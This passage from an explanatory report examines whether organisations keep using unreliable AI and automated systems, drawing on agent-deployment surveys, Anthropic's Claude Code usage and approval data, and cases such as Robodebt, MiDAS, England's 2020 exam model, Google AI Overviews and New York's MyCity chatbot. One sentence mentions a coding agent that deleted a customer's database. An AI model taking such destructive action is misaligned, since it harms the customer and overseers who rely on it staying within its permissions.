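Smaller firms also use AI more than they delegate work to it. The US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and Ipsos found that half of workers at American small businesses use AI, but only 6% of those users automate workflows with minimal human involvement. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that the obstacles included privacy or security concerns (47%), uncertainty about how AI applied to the business (41%) and lack of skills (41%). The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that among 2,473 graduates of a Goldman Sachs training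 programme for business owners, 86% used AI in August 2026, up from 56% in 2024, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

These gaps are consistent with unreliability keeping AI in minor roles, but they don't prove it, because the obstacles the Chamber found would also hold back an AI that never made a mistake.

### How developers put unreliable agents to work

Developers who build agents know more than most managers about why an organisation restricts those agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or pilot use. Reliability was the main difficulty in development. When the practitioners ranked their priorities, 38% put core technical performance (including reliability, robustness and scalability) first, 17% compliance and 3%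 governance.

According to Pan and colleagues, teams get unreliable agents into use by limiting what the agents can do until their mistakes become tolerable. Of the deployed agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems and writes a report for engineers, but can't change the systems. Another helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers by checking coverage, medical necessity and risks in a fixed order. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated test environment. Teams also tended to release agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and experts were available to notice them.

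This supports the existence reading, since the teams deployed agents they knew to be unreliable. It is also the most direct evidence from these surveys that unreliability reduces delegation, because the people who imposed the limits gave reliability as a reason. However, slow responses were another reason for keeping the number of steps low, and many teams were simply fitting agents into existing business processes.

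The study has some important gaps. Pan and colleagues found many of their participants through their own professional networks, and they analysed systems that had reached at least the pilot stage. The study therefore probably leaves out agents that firms abandoned as too unreliable, and so understates how much unreliability limits the use of AI. The data are from April to November 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since then. Three quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal set of test tasks, so most of them probably didn't know their agent's error rate.

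It is also unclear what these teams would do with a better model. Some kept old models running because a newer one had broken their agent, so improvements in models don't always reach users. Pan and colleagues suggest that human review may last as a deliberate design choice. If it does, delegation could stay limited even when agents become very reliable. Deployers would then be insensitive to reliability, but they would be limiting their use of reliable AI rather than deploying unreliable AI, which is the usual claim.

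### Records of how people use coding agents

Usage records show what people did, so they don't depend on memory or on what managers believe. The most detailed ones come from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

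Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between one instruction and the next.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that they had stopped approving every step and instead watched the agent and intervened when something went wrong. They may also have given it harder tasks that needed more correction.

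Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Prompts from users who knew the subject well set off about 12 actions on average, compared with about five for novices' prompts. The gap remained when Anthropic compared similar tasks done with the same family of models.

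The agent also worked better for the more knowledgeable users. Sessions ended in success, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time for novices and 28–33% of the time for users of intermediate skill or above. Comparing these groups is a little like comparing a less reliable agent with a more reliable one, and people delegated more to the more reliable one. But experts may also write fuller instructions that set off more work, however reliable they think the agent is. Anthropic used a model to judge expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

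Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Sarkar that is consistent with the effect of experience. It found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent. In a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, Demirer, Yang and Musolff (2026) found that coding agents increased coding activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap* argues that unreliability explains much of AI's limited effect on the economy. It cites the GitHub result as a reason to doubt that firms merely need time to reorganise, since programmers have already adapted to AI more than most people. Checking all the extra code could well be slowing releases, but so could deciding what to build or finding customers for it.

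### When approval isn't a check

Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Anthropic regards the figures for human involvement as upper bounds because its classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none. But some companies may review the agents' work later, which Anthropic can't see.

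People supervised complicated work less than simple work. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of actions on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Catalini and colleagues worry about this kind of gap.

People may approve an AI agent's actions without checking them carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off. Most requests were probably harmless. But when Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session that included one request to run a clearly dangerous command, only 13.6% refused it. Users looked harder at the agent's plans, rejecting 39% of those they saw. Counting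 every approval as human oversight therefore understates how much work people delegate to AI.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. In August 2026 it made the check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A rise in unsupervised sessions after that date could come from the new default rather than from users trusting the agent more.

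### Why rising use doesn't settle the matter

Better AI, lower prices or habit could each explain why people now use AI more and supervise it less. Anthropic's figures on automatic approval show how hard these causes are to separate. Some of the rise from 20% to over 40%, which looks like growing trust, could come from people who didn't like the product giving it up. Suppose 100 people try Claude Code, and 20 of them approve everything automatically from the first day. If all 20 stay and 50 of the other 80 leave, 40% of the remaining users approve everything automatically, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

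How long Claude Code works alone is another ambiguous measure. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic notes that the growth was smooth, with no jump at each new model, so the models' abilities can't be the only cause. This is some evidence against a tight, immediate link between AI quality and how much people delegate. But people may take weeks to notice that a model has improved, as the slow learning in the experiments suggests, and that delay would smooth out the jumps. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds throughout. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suspects that the new users and a return to ordinary work after the holidays were partly responsible.

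Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, as the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The group of users was fairly stable, but they had four months to get better at using the tool. An agent that makes fewer mistakes also needs less correction, even if people watch it just as closely.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI make similar arguments. All three companies would earn more if customers gave models more autonomy. If the overhang is real, though, it would weaken the claim that organisations hand work to AI regardless of quality, because people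 would be withholding work that AI could do.

Stagnant adoption is just as hard to interpret. The Census figures might have fallen because firms found AI unreliable, or because it was useless to them or too much trouble to set up. An AI company could run a much better test by giving a random half of its users a more reliable model, at the same speed and price, and recording how much work each half lets the AI do unchecked. The test would have to run for months so that users had time to notice the difference.

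### Does safety slow AI down where mistakes are costly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that they think safety already imposes "extremely strong" limits on how fast AI is adopted in highly consequential work. Kapoor also worked on the Princeton reliability study.

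Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a list of about 50 applications in which organisations use machine learning to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, and base decisions on the predictions. Examples include predicting whether a defendant will commit a crime or whether a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these applications use simple statistical formulas that are decades old. More complex methods are rare, and Narayanan and Kapoor found no use of transformers, the kind of model behind chatbots. They argue that safety is a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will behave in every situation.

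The list shows that new methods spread slowly in this field, but not that unreliable systems stay out of it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that these applications have proliferated. An agency that lets a crude formula decide which families to investigate has delegated the decision just as much as one that uses a modern neural network. The formula may be easier to understand, but it can still be wrong about many families. Agencies may also use simple formulas because they have little data, old computers or no staff who could build anything else. To show that safety was the reason, one would need to find organisations that rejected a more complex system as too risky.

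Self-driving cars are a better example for their argument. Developers took over two decades to get from early prototypes to real services because they had to make the cars safe enough at each stage before testing them on a larger scale. Crashes are public, and the company responsible is usually easy to identify. In the threshold model, the damage and the company's share of it are both large, so the acceptable error rate is very low and reliability largely determines when the cars can go into use.

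One of their own examples points the other way. Epic, which makes patient-record software for hospitals, developed a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, and hospitals put it into use before outside validation showed that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to the model's data, which included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. In the tests, the model could therefore partly rely on doctors who had already spotted the problem, but it didn't have that help when it needed to warn them beforehand.

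Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why complex models are hard to validate, and so why organisations should be slow to adopt them. But the hospitals adopted an unreliable system for the kind of work where they would expect the most caution. This supports the existence reading but gives little support to the insensitivity reading, because the hospitals had reason to believe the tool was accurate and might have refused it if they had known the true figures. Concern for safety can hold back a bad system only if somebody tests it properly before it goes into use, and here the proper test came afterwards.

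Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that regulators often enforce the limits, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medical devices. If a rule keeps unreliable products off the market, making a product reliable enough to pass would increase its use, even if every hospital were careless. That would contradict the insensitivity reading, but only for products the rule covers.

Slow adoption can also have causes unrelated to safety, and the essay describes one at length. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around it. If AI needs similar changes, organisations would adopt it slowly even if it were perfectly reliable. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption therefore isn't evidence that unreliability is the cause.

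### High-stakes work in 2026

Agents have reached finance and medicine, but mostly in restricted roles. Of 69 deployed agents for which Pan and colleagues had data, 44% served finance and banking, although the survey reached too few firms to show how common agents are in that industry. On Anthropic's platform, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all actions by agents in early 2026, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Agents that looked up medical records on request averaged 3.2 out of 10 for autonomy, compared with 7.7 for those that traded cryptocurrency, though Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real.

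American hospitals seem to have become less cautious since generative AI arrived. In an article excerpted in beSpacific's *AI Is Taking Over Hospitals*, a pathologist says they have lost count of the announcements of new generative AI tools at work. None of the tools, which included a "clinical reasoning tool", had FDA approval for medical use. The pathologist finds the enthusiasm unprecedented in a profession that still uses pagers and fax machines. This is one doctor's account of one medical centre, and a tool that is available to doctors doesn't necessarily make any decisions. Still, the account suggests that the regulatory limit Narayanan and Kapoor rely on has a large gap.

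Staff can also use AI when their employer is cautious about it. Ivanti found that government, health care and education had the highest rates of unsanctioned AI use and were the least likely to provide employees with AI tools. A manager at a Canadian health care company told Vanson Bourne's researchers about uploading company information to a personal AI app. The manager said they understood the security risk, but that blocking access didn't work. An official survey would record an employer like that as a slow adopter, even though its staff were already giving some of their work to AI that nobody there had tested.

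## Government decision systems: what happened after errors were known

Several governments have held inquiries or audits after automated systems penalised thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. Their findings are a good test of the persistence reading, the claim that a system stays in use after its flaws become known. Official inquiries can demand internal documents and question the people responsible, so they can establish what an organisation knew about its system's errors and when, which surveys rarely do.

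### How the systems decided

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. It took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly between the fortnights in that period. If the average was too high for the benefits the person had received, the system raised a debt unless the person could provide evidence against it. Suppose a student earned $26,000 in six months, then had no income for six months and claimed benefits. Averaging gives $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have been earning while on benefits and to owe money.

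The law based entitlement on what people actually earned each fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, concluded that the scheme neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, according to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). These figures don't give an error rate, because some of those people may have owed something, and averaging their income couldn't show who did or how much.

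In 2013, Michigan replaced human adjudicators with MiDAS, a $47 million system that decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in under two years, and that 93% of the findings the state later reviewed were wrong. According to Boing Boing (2016), more than 20,000 of the accusations were false, and the state had yet to review another 30,000 cases. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* explains that one cause was a fault in importing data, so MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed.

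In 2020, the government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and rank the pupils. Its statistical model then adjusted the grades, largely according to how earlier pupils at the same school had done. The Guardian reported that the model lowered 39.1% of 700,000 teacher assessments for A-levels, the main school-leaving exams, and raised 2.2%. There is no true error rate, since nobody sat the exams. *Written submission from Roger Taylor, Chair of Ofqual* points out that teachers vary considerably in how generously they grade, so some reductions were probably fair.

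The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the only one of these four cases that involved machine learning. From 2012 the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in documents incorrectly, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). In 2013 it introduced a model that scored applications by their risk of being wrong and used non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor, as Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes. The scandal had tens of thousands of victims. But Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021) calls the self-learning model a small but important part of it. Much of the harm came from a human policy that made parents repay the whole allowance over a partial mistake.

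Most of this evidence concerns software much simpler than a language model. It still bears on the claim about AI, because an official who learns that most fraud findings are false faces the same choice whatever produced them. The main difference is how easily officials can discover the errors. Anyone who understood Robodebt's averaging could work out on paper that it would go wrong for people with irregular earnings. The errors of a model trained on data usually show up only in testing, so an agency could use the model for longer before anyone there knew about them.

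### From knowledge to withdrawal

The table adds two later Australian systems, one that cancelled jobseekers' payments and one that decides how much home care older people receive.

| System | When officials had evidence of a problem | When they withdrew or restricted it | What prompted them | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Late 2014 (internal legal advice); December 2016 (press reports of wrong debts) | November 2019 | Two court cases, and legal advice that the government sought during the first | About five years from the first advice; nearly three from the press reports |
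| Dutch childcare benefits | No single date | October 2019, for the all-or-nothing rule | The highest administrative court changed its position | Years |
| MiDAS | By summer 2015 | Autumn 2015, when the agency said staff would check fraud findings; software still in use in December 2023 | Unclear: complaints, press reports and a lawsuit came close together | Months for unchecked fraud findings; over eight years for the software |
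| England's exam model | Before results day, 13 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | Public pressure | Four days after the results |
| Australian jobseeker payments | By July 2024 | July 2024 | The head of the department | Unclear |
| Australian aged care | By April 2026 | Still in use in late November 2026 | – | – |

The Dutch case is hard to date because several things went wrong at once. The later parliamentary inquiry found that the court had approved the all-or-nothing rule for years despite knowing its "disastrous consequences", according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024). The inquiry also blamed parliament for passing poor laws and not correcting them. Heikkila reports that the self-learning algorithm came to light only in 2019.

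Michigan delegated less to its MiDAS software but kept using it, so its response looks different depending on whether we count deployment or delegation. In August 2015 state officials were still defending MiDAS as a way to save money and catch fraud, according to Michigan Public (2015). That autumn the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said employees would start double-checking the software's findings, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports. In 2021 a memo to lawmakers still described MiDAS as the biggest barrier to Michigan residents getting benefits, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021). At the end of 2023 the agency was still promising to replace it, according to its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or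 addressed* (2023).

The state auditor's critical audits appeared in 2016, so they can't have caused the change in autumn 2015. The auditor found that only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal and that many people had never received notice of the accusation (Michigan Public, 2016). The 8% figure alone would overstate the problem, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal, but the 93% error rate in the state's own review suggests that the overstatement was small.

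### Why Robodebt lasted

In its May 2015 budget, before Robodebt existed, the Australian government counted on saving A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, mostly through Robodebt. The expected savings later grew to A$4.7 billion, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. Admitting that the method didn't work would also have meant admitting that the budget overstated the savings. The scheme ultimately saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind such forecasts so that the finance department can test them.

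Robodebt's errors could also look like successes. A company may lose a little money when its AI gives a customer a wrong answer, but an agency gains money when its debt-recovery system bills someone for a debt they don't owe and they pay. In the threshold model, the agency's share of the damage is then negative, so no error rate would make the system unprofitable, at least until a court orders refunds. Michigan had a similar incentive. Boing Boing reports that fines from false accusations went into a fund that the legislature used to balance the state's budget.

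The Australian scheme also made claimants prove that the system was wrong. Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, people had to explain a discrepancy themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The department left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. The system treated people who didn't respond as agreeing, including those who had moved house and never received a letter. The Royal Commission found that by late January 2017, 76% of those who had been through the online system had debts based on averaging.

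This arrangement deprived the department of feedback, because someone who pays a false debt without arguing looks the same in the records as someone who owed the money. In the Dutch case, parents lost their allowance without being told why, which made it hard to show that the reasons were wrong.

The people harmed also had little power. Nearly all were or had been on low incomes, and many had trouble using an online system. When newspapers reported their stories in December 2016 and January 2017, including the suicide of a young man, ministers attacked the critics in the media and described the scheme as recovering taxpayers' money from the undeserving. In the Royal Commission's view, the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically in early 2017.

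### Legal advice that officials ignored or withheld

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, told ministers in February 2015 that legislation would be needed. By March, the proposal for cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and stated that no new law was required.

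In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated the scheme and asked whether it was legal. Officials sent the Ombudsman new internal advice that supported averaging, and gave a false explanation of why it contradicted the advice from 2014. The Ombudsman's report accepted that the debts were accurate given the information available, and ministers then cited the report against critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* later found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while the cabinet proposal was being prepared, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

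Members of an appeals tribunal also ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish the decisions, which made it easier for the department running the scheme to correct those cases and carry on as before. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that the averaging was not permissible. Social Services never had the draft finalised, and Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* reports that it didn't urgently tell the department running the scheme.

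Two welfare recipients finally forced the government to act by going to the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated the first one's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But it also asked the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, for an opinion, and learned in September that averaged income alone couldn't establish a debt. In November, the government settled the second case and stopped using averaging as the only evidence of a debt.

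Robodebt is strong evidence that unreliable systems stay in use after their errors are known, but the concealment of its faults complicates that reading. Some officials understood the problem, others had been misled, and ministers didn't ask. If everyone had been indifferent to the faults, nobody would have needed to hide them. The officials who misled their colleagues and the Ombudsman presumably thought that an honest account might stop the scheme or slow it down.

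The scheme's scale is more informative about the insensitivity reading. Australia already had a more reliable method, manual reviews, and moved away from it to raise more debts. Manual reviews covered 20,000 files a year, while the automated system sent 20,000 notices a week. A more accurate automated system would have harmed fewer people but probably wouldn't have taken over much more of the work, because the government already meant to pursue all 866,857 discrepancies it had found for the first three years. In this respect the department resembled the parcel company, which used AI as much as it could at either error rate.

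### Why England dropped its exam model so quickly

England's government also had warnings about its grading model but used it anyway. One of the exam boards told the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, that the model was producing rogue results with patterns in them, according to Knowledge (XXG)'s *2020 United Kingdom school exam grading controversy*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Ofqual replied that appeals would correct the few errors. HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* (2020), published by a higher education think tank three days before the results, objected that the model judged pupils by the record of earlier pupils at their school.

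Appeals would have put the burden of correcting errors on pupils, much as Robodebt put it on welfare recipients, but this time the plan failed. Pupils received their results on the same morning, and Ofqual published the share of grades it had lowered. Williamson promised that pupils could appeal using their mock exam results, but Ofqual withdrew its guidance on those appeals on 15 August, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. Two days later the government gave pupils the grades their teachers had predicted. Ofqual told a parliamentary committee that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had withdrawn similar models.

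The errors in the exam grades were much easier to see than Robodebt's. A pupil who expected an A and got a C noticed at once, and so did the parents and the school. A person with a false debt received a private letter that didn't explain the calculation, and might not have met anyone else with the same problem. The pupils also came from every kind of family, including ones that had voted for the government, and were about to lose university places.

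Giving up the model was also easy. The teachers' grades were already available, the government hadn't counted on any savings, and it needed the model for only one summer. The main drawback was that grades would be higher than in other years, which would disadvantage later applicants competing for the same places. Robodebt differed in all these ways as well as in visibility, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered most. A government might have kept an equally visible system if dropping it had cost a billion dollars.

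### Australia after Robodebt

The Robodebt scandal made Australian officials more alert to the risks of automation, but it didn't stop them from automating decisions about benefits. In 2022 parliament changed the law so that officials had to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cancelling payments. Nobody updated the computer system, which kept cancelling payments automatically for more than two years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) found these cancellations unlawful. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* puts the number of people affected at 9,642.

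The head of the employment department paused the cancellations in July 2024 after learning that they were unlawful. The department then began reviewing the cases and paying compensation, and promised not to resume until the system complied with the law. This is the clearest example here of managers stopping a system themselves, but quality checks had missed the fault for two years, so the managers' willingness to act didn't prevent the harm. Robodebt may have contributed to the decision to pause, since it had shown how expensive and embarrassing an unlawful scheme could become. Australia was still paying for Robodebt in 2026, when the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

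The health department has been slower to change its system for aged care. Since November 2025, assessors have had to enter information about an older person into a tool. Its rules-based algorithm sorts people into funding levels, according to ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*. The assessors can't change the result, even when they think it is clinically wrong. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that some people who asked for a new assessment because their health had worsened were put in a lower category.

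No one knows how often the algorithm is wrong. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 results and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of the 224 they decided, while most of the other review requests were withdrawn. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result, so this rate can't be applied to all results. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman's October 2026 investigation found that the department had run the system unreasonably, but didn't test whether its results were correct. The department cited 22,000 trials of the assessment questions, but the Ombudsman said those trials had involved earlier versions of the tool.

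Australian ministers have acknowledged that the aged care assessment system "isn't always getting it right", according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. They have ordered an independent review and plan to let people challenge results in exceptional circumstances from January 2027. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors override the algorithm, but the lower house hadn't passed it when iTnews reported on it. In November 2026 a Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026).

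The government's reason for keeping the tool is that funding is limited and a standard method distributes it consistently. Letting staff override the tool would probably make results fairer in unusual cases, but it could also make them less consistent and more expensive, because assessors who sympathise with a person will tend to raise the level of support. An agency that wants to limit spending and treat cases consistently may value an algorithm partly because staff can't override it. Such an agency would welcome greater accuracy, but that wouldn't decide whether it uses the tool.

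A 2026 Australian bill on disability support would expand automation by letting computers make decisions that require discretion or judgement, iTnews reports, even as the attorney-general develops a framework to regulate automated decisions. In Europe, agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia were still using algorithms to look for benefit fraud in 2025, despite the Dutch scandal, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*.

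### Drafting rules with generative AI

Governments have also begun to use language models for official work while knowing that they make things up. ProPublica reported that in December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could draft safety regulations. According to attendees, the presenter wasn't very concerned about hallucinations, because staff would check the drafts, and said Gemini could do 80–90% of the work. Gemini's sample seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation. The department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule, according to a staff member.

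The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting in January 2026, "We don't even need a very good rule," according to notes that ProPublica reviewed. He wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days, instead of the months or years that complex rules can take. Staff objected that mistakes in these rules could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. The department's former acting chief AI officer compared Gemini to a high school intern.

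This supports the existence reading, because the department's leaders chose a tool that they knew made errors for work where errors can kill. But "good enough" is still a standard, and a model that produced unusable drafts would presumably fail it. Under the plan, staff would also proofread each draft and White House officials would review it, and the public can normally comment on a proposed rule before it takes effect. How much the department delegates in practice depends on how carefully these people check the drafts.

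Staff might not check the drafts carefully. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since the start of Donald Trump's second term. If each draft takes 20 minutes to produce, a smaller staff could soon have far more text to check than before. The experiments on automation bias also suggest that people tend to miss plausible errors.

It is less clear how many other agencies want to go this far. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) mentions a Treasury tool that can identify regulations to repeal and draft the documents, and tools at several agencies that sort public comments. Sorting comments delegates much less, since a person can still read them. Four senior technology officials told ProPublica that they knew of no plan to have AI write rules elsewhere in the government, and one thought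 the transportation department's claim to be leading the way was mostly marketing. Such announcements may therefore exaggerate how much work agencies have handed to AI.

### Refusals that leave no record

Scandals are a biased sample of government decisions. An agency that tests a system, finds too many errors and drops it has no victims and no reason to publicise the test. If Australian officials had taken the 2014 legal advice on Robodebt seriously, they would have dropped the proposal, and nobody outside the government would have known. Counting scandals therefore reveals almost nothing about how often governments turn down unreliable systems.

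Inquiries also tend to follow the longest-running cases, because these harm the most people and leave the most evidence. Some also depend on political luck. The party that was in opposition while Robodebt ran made an inquiry an election promise, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The typical delay between learning of a system's errors and withdrawing it is therefore probably shorter than the delays in the table.

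There is also a bias in the other direction, because some faulty systems never become known. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes a review of 23 Australian agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so. People can't easily complain about an automated decision if they don't know a computer made it, and an agency that receives no complaints may keep believing its system works.

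An agency can withdraw a faulty system without the public knowing. The employment department paused its unlawful cancellations in July 2024 but didn't tell the Ombudsman about the potential problem until December. If it had corrected the system and said nothing, the public record would lack its clearest example of managers stopping a system themselves.

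## Chatbots and commercial products: which were kept and which withdrawn

Companies have withdrawn some faulty AI products and kept others, though one would expect them to drop faulty AI sooner than governments do, because customers can leave a company more easily than benefit claimants can leave a welfare agency. Apple suspended its AI news summaries about a month after the BBC complained about them, and Zillow closed a business that bought homes at prices set largely by an algorithm once the losses became clear. But Google kept and expanded a search feature that had advised people to put glue on pizza, and programmers continued to use a coding agent that had deleted a customer's database.

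### Products that stayed in use

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written answers that appear above the ordinary search results. Soon after Google released them to everyone in the US in May 2024, users shared answers that recommended eating rocks and using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. According to Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post from that month, the advice about rocks came from a satirical article and the advice about glue from a discussion forum. Google said that it had tested the feature extensively before launch and that the overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that quotes a web page at the top of the results. Google kept the feature and made more than a dozen changes to it, such as relying less on satire and forum posts and showing no overview for nonsensical questions.

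Google AI Overviews spread from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories in 2025 (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). By June 2026 the feature had more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*.

Google's AI Overviews also became more accurate. At the request of the New York Times, the start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches from a standard test of factual questions. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. Google objected that the test contained errors and didn't resemble real searches. The answers became harder to check over the same months, because the share of correct answers that the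 linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Xu and colleagues broke overviews from their own searches into 98,020 claims. The cited pages contradicted 4.1% of them and didn't address another 7.0%, though some of those claims may still be true.

The Star's article puts the number of wrong answers at tens of millions an hour, which seems to assume that every Google search produces an overview, but only 13.7% did in Xu and colleagues' sample. With five trillion searches a year and a 9% error rate, that would make about seven million wrong answers an hour. This is only a rough correction, because their sample was of trending US searches. The Decoder also points out that Oumi's test had no baseline. People who read ordinary search results get some things wrong too, and nobody has measured whether they are better informed with or without overviews.

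Google has good commercial reasons to keep the feature. Its advertisements still appear on pages with an overview, sometimes above it. A field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite found that overviews reduced clicks to other websites by 38% without making users more satisfied. Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop* reports that Reid, Google's head of search, has said overviews lead people to search more. A reader who gets a wrong answer may never find out, so Google bears little of the damage. But Google improved the feature while expanding it, so the growth doesn't show that accuracy made no difference.

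New York's MyCity chatbot lasted more than two years despite having no comparable commercial value. Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, had heard about an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about refunds. "That can't happen to government," Kim told a panel, according to The Markup (2024), because the city couldn't risk losing people's trust even once. After the press exposed the MyCity chatbot's errors, Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix it. THE CITY (2024) reported that the city relabelled it a "beta product" and told users not to treat its answers as legal advice, although its main purpose was to explain the city's rules to businesses.

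In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot to cover all city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) examined its performance that summer. The technology office claimed that over 95% of the chatbot's answers were accurate. Auditors recalculated the figure for August 2025 using all the questions people had asked, and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. When they asked the same question about business rubbish collection twice, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. Of the 70 users who rated an answer in July and August, 50 rated it badly. People asked only about 2,200 questions in those two months, or around 35 a day.

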